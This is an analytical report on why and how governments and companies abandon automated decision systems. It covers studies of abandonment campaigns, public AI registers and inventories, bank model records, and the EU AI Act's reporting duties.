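Amazon's recruiting tool, MiDAS, SyRI and Robodebt became well known because something went wrong and outsiders found out. Three research teams have collected much larger sets of abandoned systems, which help to distinguish common patterns from those peculiar to the famous cases. Johnson and colleagues traced 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which led the owner to abandon the system. Chappidi and Singh searched a database of AI incidents, found 91 abandoned systems, and asked practitioners about projects they had dropped. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled.

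Many of the systems in these studies were never in use, so abandoning them was not retirement. Owners abandoned 77 of the 91 systems that Chappidi and Singh studied (85 per cent) after deployment. Only 31 of the 61 government systems had been deployed. Another 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many of them on police facial recognition, that seem to have come before any use. Johnson and colleagues report that most of the abandoned algorithms they studied had been deployed, but give no number.

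The three sets of cases also overlap. Johnson and colleagues reviewed the same incident database that Chappidi and Singh used, and SyRI is in both their set and the Redden team's. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it comes from counting the same cases twice.

### The six phases of a campaign

Johnson and colleagues found their cases in research articles, three incident databases and conversations with campaigners and academics. They chose 40 that had enough public documents for a timeline and together covered a range of fields, from chatbots to policing. They stopped adding cases when new ones raised no new themes. This is a sensible way to learn how campaigns unfold, but the sample isn't representative, so 24 out of 40 is not an estimate of the overall success rate.

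They divide a campaign into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Discovery is when outsiders learn that a system exists or that it does harm. In February 2017 Pittsburgh began a trial of predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast where crime is likely. The city did not tell residents, who could learn of the trial only in October 2018, when researchers published a paper about it. In diagnosis, critics gather evidence. Students at the university involved requested public records, which showed that the city had not meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods it was policing this way.

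Dissemination means spreading the criticism. In June 2020 the students held online teach-ins and collected 3,600 signatures, and the city said the trial had ended. The council banned predictive policing in September.

During the dialogue phase, the owner answers its critics or refuses to. NEDA, a US charity for people with eating disorders, offered a chatbot called Tessa. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. A vice-president of the charity accused her of lying, then deleted and retracted the comment. Two days after the activist's post, the charity announced it would shut Tessa down.

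In the decision phase, the owner can do nothing, repair the system, abandon it by choice, or abandon it because a law or court requires it. Owners often try a repair first. The "death" phase covers winding the system down and any attempt to remedy past harm. Phases can repeat, overlap or be skipped.

They describe campaigns, though, so they fit only retirements that involved one. An office that stops using a program because the licence has become too expensive goes straight to the decision.

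### Why some retirements took a week and others years

The quickest well-known case is the algorithm that UK exam boards used during the pandemic in 2020 to set grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. The prime minister called the system "robust" and "dependable". Students protested, and a week after the results came out the boards withdrew the grades and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments.

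Arkansas took far longer to abandon RUGS, an algorithm that decided how many hours of home care a person could receive under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nearly half of the recipients suffered substantial cuts. One wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessors, and nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours had fallen. Officials defended RUGS as "much more objective" than human assessors and pointed to recipients whose hours had gone up. When people sued, the state argued that they had to exhaust its appeals process first, but the state's supreme court disagreed. Arkansas abandoned RUGS three years after the recipient's request.

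In Idaho, the health department used a formula to set individual Medicaid budgets for people with disabilities. The department claimed that the formula was a trade secret, so the claimants focused on arguing that the state had given them no fair chance to contest the cuts. The court held the formula unconstitutional. A settlement in 2017 let people whose budgets had been cut keep their original amounts. The claimants' lawyers had spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to reach the settlement.

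Johnson and colleagues found that every retirement forced by a court or government agency took significantly longer than the others. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 43 disputes, many from the same set, supports this finding. It reports that the Arkansas dispute lasted seven years, and that Idaho's had lasted more than 14 because the state had still not fully carried out the 2017 settlement. The exam-grade dispute ended in the year it began.

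This does not prove that courts cause the delay. People usually sue owners who have already refused to stop, so the court cases include the most stubborn owners. The systems also differ. Every student received a grade and knew that an algorithm had set it, whereas someone whose care hours fall may not know that software was involved. Teachers' assessments could replace the algorithm's grades immediately, while a state that gives up an algorithm for allocating care has to find and train people to do the work. Pi and colleagues found that disputes ended quickly when the harm was immediate, the responsible organisation was obvious and a cheap alternative existed. A lawsuit against the exam boards might also have taken years, but the dispute ended without one.

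A regulator can also ban an organisation from using a technology it has already retired. Rite Aid, a US drugstore chain, stopped using facial recognition in 2020 after a Reuters investigation. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, banned the company from using the technology for five years.

### What owners explained and corrected

Most owners who abandoned a system in the Johnson set did so by choice. Relatively few published a reason, and those who did mostly cited harm. The team worked from public documents and suspected that owners had other reasons they did not mention, such as shareholder pressure or financial forecasts. Amazon's silence about why it ended its recruiting project therefore seems normal, and the Dutch government's letter to parliament about SyRI was better than average, despite its omissions.

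When owners give a reason for retiring a system, it may be the least embarrassing one. Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics said could spread misinformation. Chappidi and Singh note that the university spokesperson's public statement mentioned only the cost of keeping the model online. Cost may well have mattered, but users would not have learned from the statement that they should distrust what Alpaca had written.

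Most owners in the Johnson set who had used a system before abandoning it did not reconsider its past decisions. Oregon, for example, stopped using a program that screened reports of child neglect and abuse, but as far as the researchers knew, the state did not reopen closed investigations. The UK exam boards and Idaho, however, corrected decisions for everyone affected.

Payments were rarer still. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people who had sued, while hundreds of others with similar cuts received nothing. The algorithm's developer, interRAI, paid nothing. Johnson and colleagues also mention the Dutch government's €30,000 payments, but those went to parents in the childcare benefits scandal, and the Dutch system in their list is SyRI, so their cases include even less compensation than they suggest. The mass refunds for Robodebt and for Dutch students look exceptional by comparison.

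The researchers may have missed some corrections. Frimpong points out that reporting on AI concentrates on systems in use, so there is little evidence about what organisations do after they withdraw one. An owner could have reopened a few files unnoticed, but a correction on the scale of the exam grades would be hard to miss because thousands of people would receive letters.

PredPol, a predictive policing product, illustrates a different problem with counting retirements, because the product continued after one customer stopped using it. The Los Angeles police began using it in 2011. Johnson and colleagues write that the police used it for nine years and let the contract lapse in 2019, but those dates are only eight years apart. Redden and colleagues date the end to 2020. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the product, the company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its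 slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with one about community policing. Public records requests showed that it still had contracts with dozens of US cities, many of them previously undisclosed. In 2023 SoundThinking, which sells the gunshot detector ShotSpotter to police, acquired intellectual property from Geolitica, and it still maintains versions of the software.

PredPol is nevertheless one of the 24 abandoned systems, because Johnson and colleagues include any product that at least one customer dropped. That definition suits a study of campaigns, which usually target one customer at a time, but not a count of retirements.

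Outcomes can also change after a study records them. Missouri published its plan for a new home-care algorithm before using it. A coalition of legal aid groups and researchers tested the algorithm on assessments of 1,200 patients and found that it would severely cut care for a large group. Johnson and colleagues use Missouri to illustrate how early notice can lead an owner to give up a system before it does harm. Pi and colleagues, writing two years later, classified the outcome as a technical repair.

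### Reasons that reach the public and reasons that stay inside

Chappidi and Singh studied more systematically why organisations abandon AI systems. They used the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, as of October 2025. One field records how the organisation responded. They searched it for words such as "termination", "suspension" and "withdrawal", which reduced 2,109 entries to 143. They then read these entries and the linked news coverage, and excluded 52 because the case did not involve an AI system or the owner had not abandoned it. The other 91 date from 2016 to 2025.

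The exclusions removed some cases in which an organisation retired only one function of a system. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, dropped facial analysis but kept the rest of its product. Chappidi and Singh did not count this as abandonment, although it resembles the halt to MiDAS's automatic fraud findings.

To learn about systems that never make the news, they also surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI, recruiting through professional networks such as LinkedIn. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects.

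The paper's text and its summary table give different counts for the incident cases. This comparison uses the counts in the text, which come with more detail, and the table below shows both. An organisation could have several reasons, so the columns add up to more than the number of cases.

| Reason for abandoning the system | Incident cases, text (of 91) | Incident cases, summary table (of 91) | Surveyed projects (of 12) |
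|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or privacy | 81 | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or pressure from users, staff, experts or the public | 48 | 45 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Technical problems during development or use | 26 | 23 | 11 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Changed priorities or weak support from managers | 3 | 10 | 8 |

The survey column above uses the paper's case-by-case list. The paper's summary also counts five projects that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but did not. Using the summary's counts would change the order of only the last two reasons. An appendix gives different reasons for one project, and using those would change four of the survey figures by one.

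Ethical concerns appear in 89 per cent of the incident cases and a quarter of the surveyed projects. Technical problems appear in 29 per cent of the incident cases and all but one of the surveyed projects. One organisation gave up building its own large language model because it had too little data, the model performed poorly and buying one was easier. A project to identify high-risk labour operations at sea had trouble getting reliable data on which vessels had committed offences. Few respondents described any formal process for deciding whether to go ahead.

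The data cannot show that organisations care about money and performance in private but talk about ethics in public, because only one of the 12 projects, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, had reached deployment. Developers tend to drop software that doesn't work before anyone uses it, so technical problems would probably dominate early decisions even if organisations published all their reasons. Complaints about discrimination usually arise only after a system has discriminated against someone.

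The sources also differ. News coverage of a scandal seldom includes the project's budget, while a respondent who worked on a project may know its budget well. The repository collects controversies, so ethical concerns are likely to be common in it. Because the other group consists of only 12 volunteers' projects, the contrast is suggestive at best.

The government cases complicate it further. The Data Justice Lab, the research group to which Redden and her colleagues belonged, collected them between February and September 2020. It asked experts for examples from Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the UK and the US, and searched news coverage and official documents. It then studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people. The team recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision:

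| Factor | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| The agency's doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
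| Other | 5 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

Effectiveness is the leading factor here, although these are public cases too. The difference is partly due to the categories. Protests and press investigations are forms of pressure on an agency, and the protesters often objected to discrimination, which Chappidi and Singh would have counted as an ethical concern. But half of the governments also doubted that their systems worked. Amazon's tool and SyRI had likewise worked less well than their owners hoped.

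"Legal action" includes court challenges to systems and nine cases in which city councils banned a technology. The team warns that it is hard to tell whether press coverage caused a decision or came before it without causing it.

Procurement problems seldom make the news, but they can lead an organisation to drop a system or make it hard to drop. Officials in Los Angeles County decided against a risk score for child welfare cases partly because they could not see how its variables affected a family's score. Indiana wanted to end a contract for a system that had wrongly denied thousands of people food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits, but the supplier insisted on the agreed terms, leading to a long court battle.

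### The retirements nobody hears about

All three collections depend on public information. The incident database relies on published reports, Johnson and colleagues needed enough documents to build a timeline, and the Data Justice Lab deliberately looked for what was easy to find. The survey went beyond public information, but only reached people willing to describe a project they had given up. This is a selection effect, meaning that the way cases get into a collection changes what it appears to show.

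Suppose, with invented figures, that organisations retire 1,000 systems in a year, 900 because of cost or age and 100 because the systems harmed people. Journalists hear about 18 of the first group and 60 of the second. A researcher who collects all 78 known cases would find harm in 77 per cent of them, although the true share is 10 per cent.

The researcher also could not work out the total number of retirements from the collected cases. If there had been only 200 routine retirements and journalists had heard about 9 per cent of them, the collection would contain the same 78 cases, and the true share of harmful retirements would be a third.

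The 91 abandoned systems cannot be used to calculate a retirement rate. They make up 4.3 per cent of the database's entries, but those entries are incidents and controversies rather than a sample of AI systems. The response field may also omit cases where an owner quietly dropped a program a year after the bad publicity. Calculating a rate would require counts of all systems in use and all systems retired, and nobody has either.

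Some of the missing cases were never secret. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried out a predictive policing system called PRECOBS for four years, commissioned an independent review and decided not to continue. The Data Justice Lab learned of it by looking for cancelled systems. People who compile incident databases have little reason to record an orderly ending like this, or the routine replacement of one commercial language model by another, even when the maker publishes the shutdown date.

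Few owners in the Johnson set explained their decision, even though they faced campaigners and often reporters. Owners whom nobody is asking have even less reason to publish an explanation, so the share of all retirements with a public reason is probably lower. Harm attracts attention, so harmful systems are overrepresented among the known cases. Many silent retirements may have left no wrong decisions to correct, so a low rate of correction among them would not be alarming in itself.

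When an organisation retires a system silently, outsiders cannot tell whether the system did harm, as with the Michigan fraud findings before the claimants found a lawyer. Redden and colleagues' first recommendation was public registers of automated systems, and they said that without registers it was hard to identify patterns with certainty.

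## What public registers say about systems no longer in use

Public registers record some retirements but almost never the reasons for them. The Dutch Algorithm Register, the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the US government's inventory of AI use cases, and the EU AI Act's database of high-risk systems all let an owner mark a system as retired, but none has a field for the reason.

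| Register | Who has to file | How an entry shows a stop | Do old entries stay visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Ministries, by agreement; other public bodies may | Status and end date | The end-date field implies that they do |
| UK standard | Central government departments; other public bodies may | "Retired" as the phase | The "Retired" option implies that they do |
| US federal inventory | Federal agencies, except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies | "Retired" as the stage of development | For one annual list, after which the agency may drop them |
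| EU database | Providers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | A status that the provider keeps up to date | The Act sets no period |

### Status boxes and end dates

The Dutch register's design is the most useful to someone contesting an old decision, because the interior ministry's (Ministerie van BZK) publication standard has separate fields for an algorithm's status, start date and end date.

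Owners do not always keep their entries up to date, though. In March 2026 the Algorithm Register held 1,373 algorithms. On one page of ten entries, owners had marked eight algorithms as in use and two as in development, and had left the impact assessment blank on nine. They had last changed all ten between 31 May and 4 June 2024. One of the ten, the Occupancy Rate profile, compares the number of people registered at an address with the size of the home. Its owner classes it as "impactful" and lists it as "In use", but a reader could not tell whether the owner still used it or had stopped without updating the entry. Another entry describes a land registry chatbot called Loki as something "we investigated", yet its status is "In development". Ten adjacent entries can't show how common outdated statuses are across the whole register.

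In the UK, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* requires central government departments to file records and encourages other organisations to do so. Version 2.1 of the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* has a compulsory phase field with six options: idea, design, development, beta or pilot, production, and retired. An organisation can choose only one, so changing "Production" to "Retired" removes the earlier phase, which was the easiest way for a reader to tell whether the tool ever got beyond a pilot.

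In the EU database, only providers report a system's status. Under Annex VIII of the AI Act, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state whether it is on the market or in service, no longer so, or recalled. Public bodies that use the system file a shorter form with their contact details, a link to the provider's entry and summaries of their impact assessments, but no status field. If a city drops a benefit-scoring program that the supplier still sells, the provider's entry correctly stays "on the market" and the city has nowhere to record that it has stopped using the program. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. The registration duty belongs to a set of rules that the European Commission has proposed to delay, so the database has had no time to collect retired entries.

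### How the American rules on old entries changed

The US inventory has existed the longest and contains the most retirements. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies each year what to file, and it has loosened the rules on retired uses. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) told agencies that they "must not remove" retired uses from their lists, and its form included a "Date Retired" field. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an agency to list a use as retired only once, in the inventory following the year in which it was operational. After that, the agency may leave it out but may not reuse its identification number. The 2025 form still has a field for the date a use became operational, but none for the date it was retired.

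The 2025 definition also leaves out short-lived tools. A retired use is one that the agency reported the year before and has since discontinued. If an agency starts scoring grant applications with a new tool in February and stops in October, it never has to list the tool. The tool does not count as retired because it was not in the previous winter's inventory, and by the next winter it is no longer in use.

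OMB lets agencies withhold an entry from the public where the law allows, but not to hide inefficiency, legal violations or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment.

### Counting the retired entries

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and had retired roughly 9 per cent of them, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about 320 retirements, equivalent to about 15 per cent of the roughly 2,100 entries in the 2024 inventory. The share of live uses retired was probably higher, because some of those entries had already ended.

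The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for more than a fifth of these retirements. MeriTalk reported that the department listed 367 uses, with 138 deployed, 21 being piloted, 136 still being developed or bought, and 72 retired. According to Nextgov's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026), all 72 had been in the department's 2024 inventory. That inventory had 229 entries, so the department retired nearly a third of them in about a year.

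These counts include both systems withdrawn from use and projects dropped during development, because the official category covers any use whose "development and/or use has since been discontinued". That could be a diagnostic tool that doctors relied on for years or a project that never left the laboratory. Even so, 320 in one year is several times the 91 that Chappidi and Singh found for a decade. Most of the 320 probably harmed nobody and would have gone unnoticed without the inventory.

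Entries for retired systems also tend to lack detail. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* examined the 2024 inventory of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which covers immigration enforcement, border control and airport security. In 63 per cent of the entries, mostly for new or retired projects, the department had not stated whether the system used personal information. People need this information to find out whether a retired system held data about them.

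### The deadline of 3 April 2026

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards around "high-impact" AI or safely discontinue it. High-impact AI is AI whose output is the principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe and a way to appeal. If a system falls short, the agency must be ready to suspend it until it complies. If the agency cannot properly reduce the risks, it must "cease the use of the AI", which would normally mean retiring the system.

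Federal agencies had several ways to meet the AI risk management deadline without retiring any systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what 28 agencies did that April, and its *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) covers the inventory update that DHS posted in July, more than three months late.

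| What the agency did | Example | Effect on the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Retired the system | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) dropped a risk score and a résumé screening tool | No longer apply |
| Moved it back to a pilot | ICE did this with a licence plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 | Apply only "where practicable" |
| Decided that it was not high-impact | The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory | No longer required |
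| Waived a safeguard | The Department of Energy waived independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos | That safeguard falls away |
| Kept it running with gaps | The Environmental Protection Agency had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use | Overdue |

The public updates show at least four retirements of high-impact uses, three at DHS and one at the State Department. Veterans Affairs moved another four from deployed to either "pre-deployment" or "retired". Even if all four were retired, the total would be eight of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory. Yet Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), published less than two weeks after the deadline, found that more than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about their safeguards. A missing answer doesn't prove that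 the safeguard was missing, and agencies filled in many blanks later. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update when FedScoop checked in April, so eight could be an undercount. But agencies seem to have responded to the deadline far more often by completing paperwork and relabelling uses than by retiring them.

Some agencies described what they had stopped using in terms that outsiders could not check. The Department of Labor told FedScoop it had "paused or discontinued" every use that fell short, without naming any or saying which were paused. A State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned none of its AI, although its new inventory listed a high-impact pilot from earlier in the year as retired. The spokesperson may not have counted ending a pilot as decommissioning.

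Relabelling a system as lower-impact is harder to defend. Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity check for travellers was not high-impact, gave no reason, and erased the safeguard information it had already filled in. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called this possibly the most troubling entry because the agency had "deleted the evidence" of work it had done. An agency may have sound reasons for a downgrade, and DHS gave some for a visa database that it described as a search tool. But when an agency records no reason, readers can't tell whether it reassessed the system or was avoiding the rules.

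### A full entry and a deleted one

ICE's entry for the Hurricane Score, one of the two tools it retired, is among the fullest in any register. The score was for immigrants whom ICE supervises in the community instead of detaining. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* gave its starting date as 1 February 2019. An officer or analyst entered what ICE already knew about a person, including sex and age, and a machine-learning model trained on closed cases compared it with patterns among people who had absconded. The model then scored the person's estimated risk from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest. ICE wrote that officers "may then consider this score, along with many other factors", when deciding whether to change someone's level of supervision or the technology used to track them.

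ICE also stated that a wrong score could lead to stricter or looser conditions than a person should have, and that people could not appeal because of the law, government policy or operational limits. The Dutch government never published anything comparable about SyRI.

The entry was this detailed while ICE was still using the score. When DHS marked the score as retired in July 2026, FedScoop reported no public explanation from the department. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, guessed that the score "didn't actually help them in the way that they intended". ICE had already recorded testing, an impact assessment, an independent review and monitoring as complete, so the April deadline does not obviously explain the retirement.

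A person whose supervision ICE tightened in 2023 could therefore find out that the score existed, roughly how it worked, when it started and that it had ended by July 2026. The inventory does not show how many other people had a score, whether officers would review supervision conditions based partly on a score, or whether old scores stay on file. If OMB keeps its 2025 rule, DHS must list the score as retired in the next inventory and may then remove the entry.

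Readers learn least when an entry is deleted. In the same July update, DHS deleted its entry for AskTSA, a tool that had sorted and summarised travellers' questions for airport security staff since December 2024. DHS did not mark the tool as retired or explain the deletion. It might have stopped using the tool or moved it into another entry, or the tool might have fallen outside the inventory's rules. Nothing suggests that AskTSA harmed anyone, but an agency could delete a harmful system's entry in the same way.

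### How complete the registers are

The registers have grown fast, which makes them look more complete than they are. The Dutch register had 123 algorithms in 2023, and the minister told the Tweede Kamer that only some of those entries had every field filled in. It now has eleven times as many. *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024), a critique by the Dutch transparency group Open State, reports that ministries had supplied only 4 per cent of the entries as of December 2024. Bodies such as municipalities supplied the rest.

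Ministerie van VWS's *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2024), a letter from the health minister, reports that all ministries agreed to bring the register up to date in 2025, with at least their high-risk algorithms in it. In a later letter, the ministry said its organisations had finished the high-risk group. For the next group, the "impactful" algorithms, each organisation that had some in use was to publish at least one by the end of 2025. This modest target does not cover algorithms that an organisation has already stopped using.

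American auditors have found similar problems for years. After reviewing federal inventories, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told 15 agencies to add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance. It later told the IRS to check the quality of its entries, and the IRS agreed. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses by the April deadline. In September its inspector general asked it to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

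Tracking one system from year to year is harder than it should be. Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name, or about half of the 2024 list. The unmatched half must include uses that agencies renamed, merged, rewrote or dropped, and a researcher can't separate these groups. Some agencies do not publish identification numbers, and OMB left the numbers out of its combined lists for 2023 and 2024. OMB sensibly bans agencies from reusing a retired number, but the ban helps outsiders only if they can see the numbers.

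### Whether anyone needs to read them

Critics of public registers argue that organisations fill them in voluntarily or carelessly and that few members of the public ever look at them. The first criticism is right about much of the public sector outside central government, and in the United States even a legal duty has produced patchy entries. Low readership is plausible, since someone who has just lost a benefit is unlikely to begin by searching a list of 1,373 algorithms, but it is harder to test. Brookings measured what agencies filed, not who read it. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023) was a qualitative study of users for the Dutch interior ministry, so it could explore how people experience the register but not how many use it.

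A register can be useful even with very few readers if they include journalists, researchers and lawyers. FedScoop noticed the deleted AskTSA entry and the erased safeguards by comparing DHS's July list with its January one. Tech Policy Press' *Five findings from an analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* used the 2024 inventory to report that DHS had shut down two programs by the end of that year. One looked for signs of fraud in asylum applications and the other predicted whether officials would approve certain immigration requests. An applicant's lawyer could use that information even if the applicant had never heard of the inventory. In the Netherlands, Bagchi's study of ten cities drew on the national register.

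Judges could use such records too. In the Michigan case, a dated public entry would have committed the state to an account that claimants' lawyers could test against the files, though it would not have proved to Judge Cleland that staff were really making the fraud decisions.

Outsiders can trace changes to a register only if its records are dated and preserved. FedScoop could compare two versions because it knew what the first one contained. For older versions, outsiders often depend on saved copies, such as the one the American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts branch holds of DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) page, from when the department still labelled discontinued projects "inactive". OMB publishes its combined inventory on GitHub, which keeps dated versions of files, so changes there are easier to trace than those on an agency's own website. The simplest improvement to all four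 registers would be to stop owners from deleting an entry or overwriting its earlier status. Owners would instead add "retired" and a date to the existing entry.

### Model inventories in banks

American bank supervisors expected banks to keep records of retired models long before governments began publishing AI registers. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that a bank's inventory of models should cover those in use, under development or "recently retired". The term "model" covers almost any quantitative method for producing estimates, including credit scores. If a bank refuses a loan in March and replaces its scoring model in May, an examiner in September can still look up the old model, who was responsible for it and when somebody last checked that it worked.

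A bank's inventory is for the bank and its supervisors, so a loan applicant can't look it up. But it avoids two weaknesses of public registers, because an examiner can ask to see the model behind an entry and the bank can include details that it would never publish.

The three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists SR 11-7 among the withdrawn documents, along with a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance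 with Risk-Based Approach* still counts the model inventory among the core pillars of supervision. But the 2011 sentence about recently retired models lapsed with the rest of the document, so an examiner can no longer cite it when a bank deletes an old model's record.

The new guidance also excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving" (American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). So it doesn't tell a bank to keep any record of a customer service chatbot that it withdraws for giving people bad advice. A smaller bank may not need an inventory at all, unless its models create significant risk.

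### Looking up the earlier cases

None of the retired systems in the earlier cases had to appear in any of the four registers when its owner stopped it.

| System | When it stopped | Why no register had to list it |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | August 2015 | A state agency ran them, and the US inventory covers federal agencies |
| Amazon's recruiting tool | By early 2017 | A private company built it, before the EU database existed |
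| Dutch childcare allowance model | 2019 | The Dutch register did not exist yet |
| Robodebt's averaging | November 2019 | None of the four registers covers Australia |
| SyRI | February 2020 | The Dutch register did not exist yet |
| DUO's risk selection | June 2023 | The ministries' target date for the register was 2025 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | February 2026 | The government registers list what public bodies use, not what companies sell |

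Timing explains many of the gaps in the table, but some would remain today. Michigan's system apparently ran on fixed rules, and OMB's 2024 guidance excluded software whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules", so a federal agency with an identical system could have left it out of its inventory. Robodebt's averaging would have qualified for the same exemption. The Dutch register is better on this point because it covers algorithms, not only AI, and the DUO formula would belong in it.

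An inventory that lists uses need not record the retirement of a model such as GPT-4o. More than three quarters of the largest federal agencies reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Under the 2025 guidance, agencies can report everyday tasks, such as drafting documents or summarising reports, as a single collective entry. If the supplier replaces the model behind the chatbot, the task stays the same, so the inventory does not have to change.

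ICE's résumé screening tool is the closest match to an earlier case, Amazon's tool, which did much the same job and became public only through a leak. ICE first deployed its tool in January 2026 and had retired it by July. Within months, anyone could see that the tool had existed, that ICE considered it high-impact and that ICE had stopped using it. ICE did not have to explain whether the tool had treated applicants unfairly, or tell those it had screened. Once the EU's rules apply, a company that builds such a tool for its own hiring in the EU will count as the provider and have to register it. The company will have to update the status when it stops using the tool, but the form won't require a reason.

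## Whether retiring a system should have to be reported

A register entry helps only people who look it up, whereas a report goes to an authority that can ask questions and demand documents. The main AI laws in the EU and the United States require reports about harm or risk, which may mention a retirement as part of the owner's response, but they do not require owners to report the retirement itself. Under American medical device law, by contrast, a manufacturer that removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report the removal.

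### Faulty systems under the EU's AI Act

The Act divides reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, between the provider and the "deployers", the organisations that use the system. According to *Article 20* in the European Commission's online edition, a provider with reason to think that such a system breaks the rules must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. It has to tell an authority only if the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, according to ai-act-law.eu. The notice must describe the fault and the provider's response, which could include retiring the system.

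Under *Article 3* in the Commission's edition, a provider "withdraws" a system by keeping it from reaching more customers, which is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning. If a supplier withdrew a benefit-scoring program, cities that had already bought it could all keep using it to score claimants. Getting those cities to stop would be a "recall", which is closer to retirement.

*Article 26* requires a city that uses the program to suspend it, and to inform the supplier and the authority without undue delay, if the city has reason to think the program may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The city does not have to report later whether the suspension became permanent. It must keep the program's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. A claimant who learns in September that the program scored her in January may find that the city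 has already deleted the record.

*Article 73* of the Act sets out a separate procedure for serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, the category that matters for a hiring tool. The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

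The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) cites a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender as an example of an infringement. But the Commission wants reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's bill of rights). It fears that authorities would otherwise receive many notices that need no action.

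A large-scale threshold suits a system that fails conspicuously better than one like MiDAS, which wronged people one at a time, with each appeal judge seeing a single case. The owner has the totals, so it effectively decides whether the threshold has been reached. The legal article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also criticises the Act's approach to seriousness as vague.

After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but until it has told the authorities it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later search for the causes. The draft guidance gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. Deleting a faulty model the day after an incident would presumably count too. This rule is the closest the Act comes to preserving the evidence in a retired system, and it applies only after a serious incident.

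The wording also leaves a small gap for organisations that build their own tools. Article 73 covers systems "placed on the Union market", while Article 20 also covers systems "put into service", which includes those a company develops for its own use. A company in Amazon's position could argue that it never placed its recruiting tool on the market. This would probably not help it much, because it would also be the deployer, and deployers must report serious incidents to the authority too.

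### When the EU rules start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025. It postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment and benefits to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before the original deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

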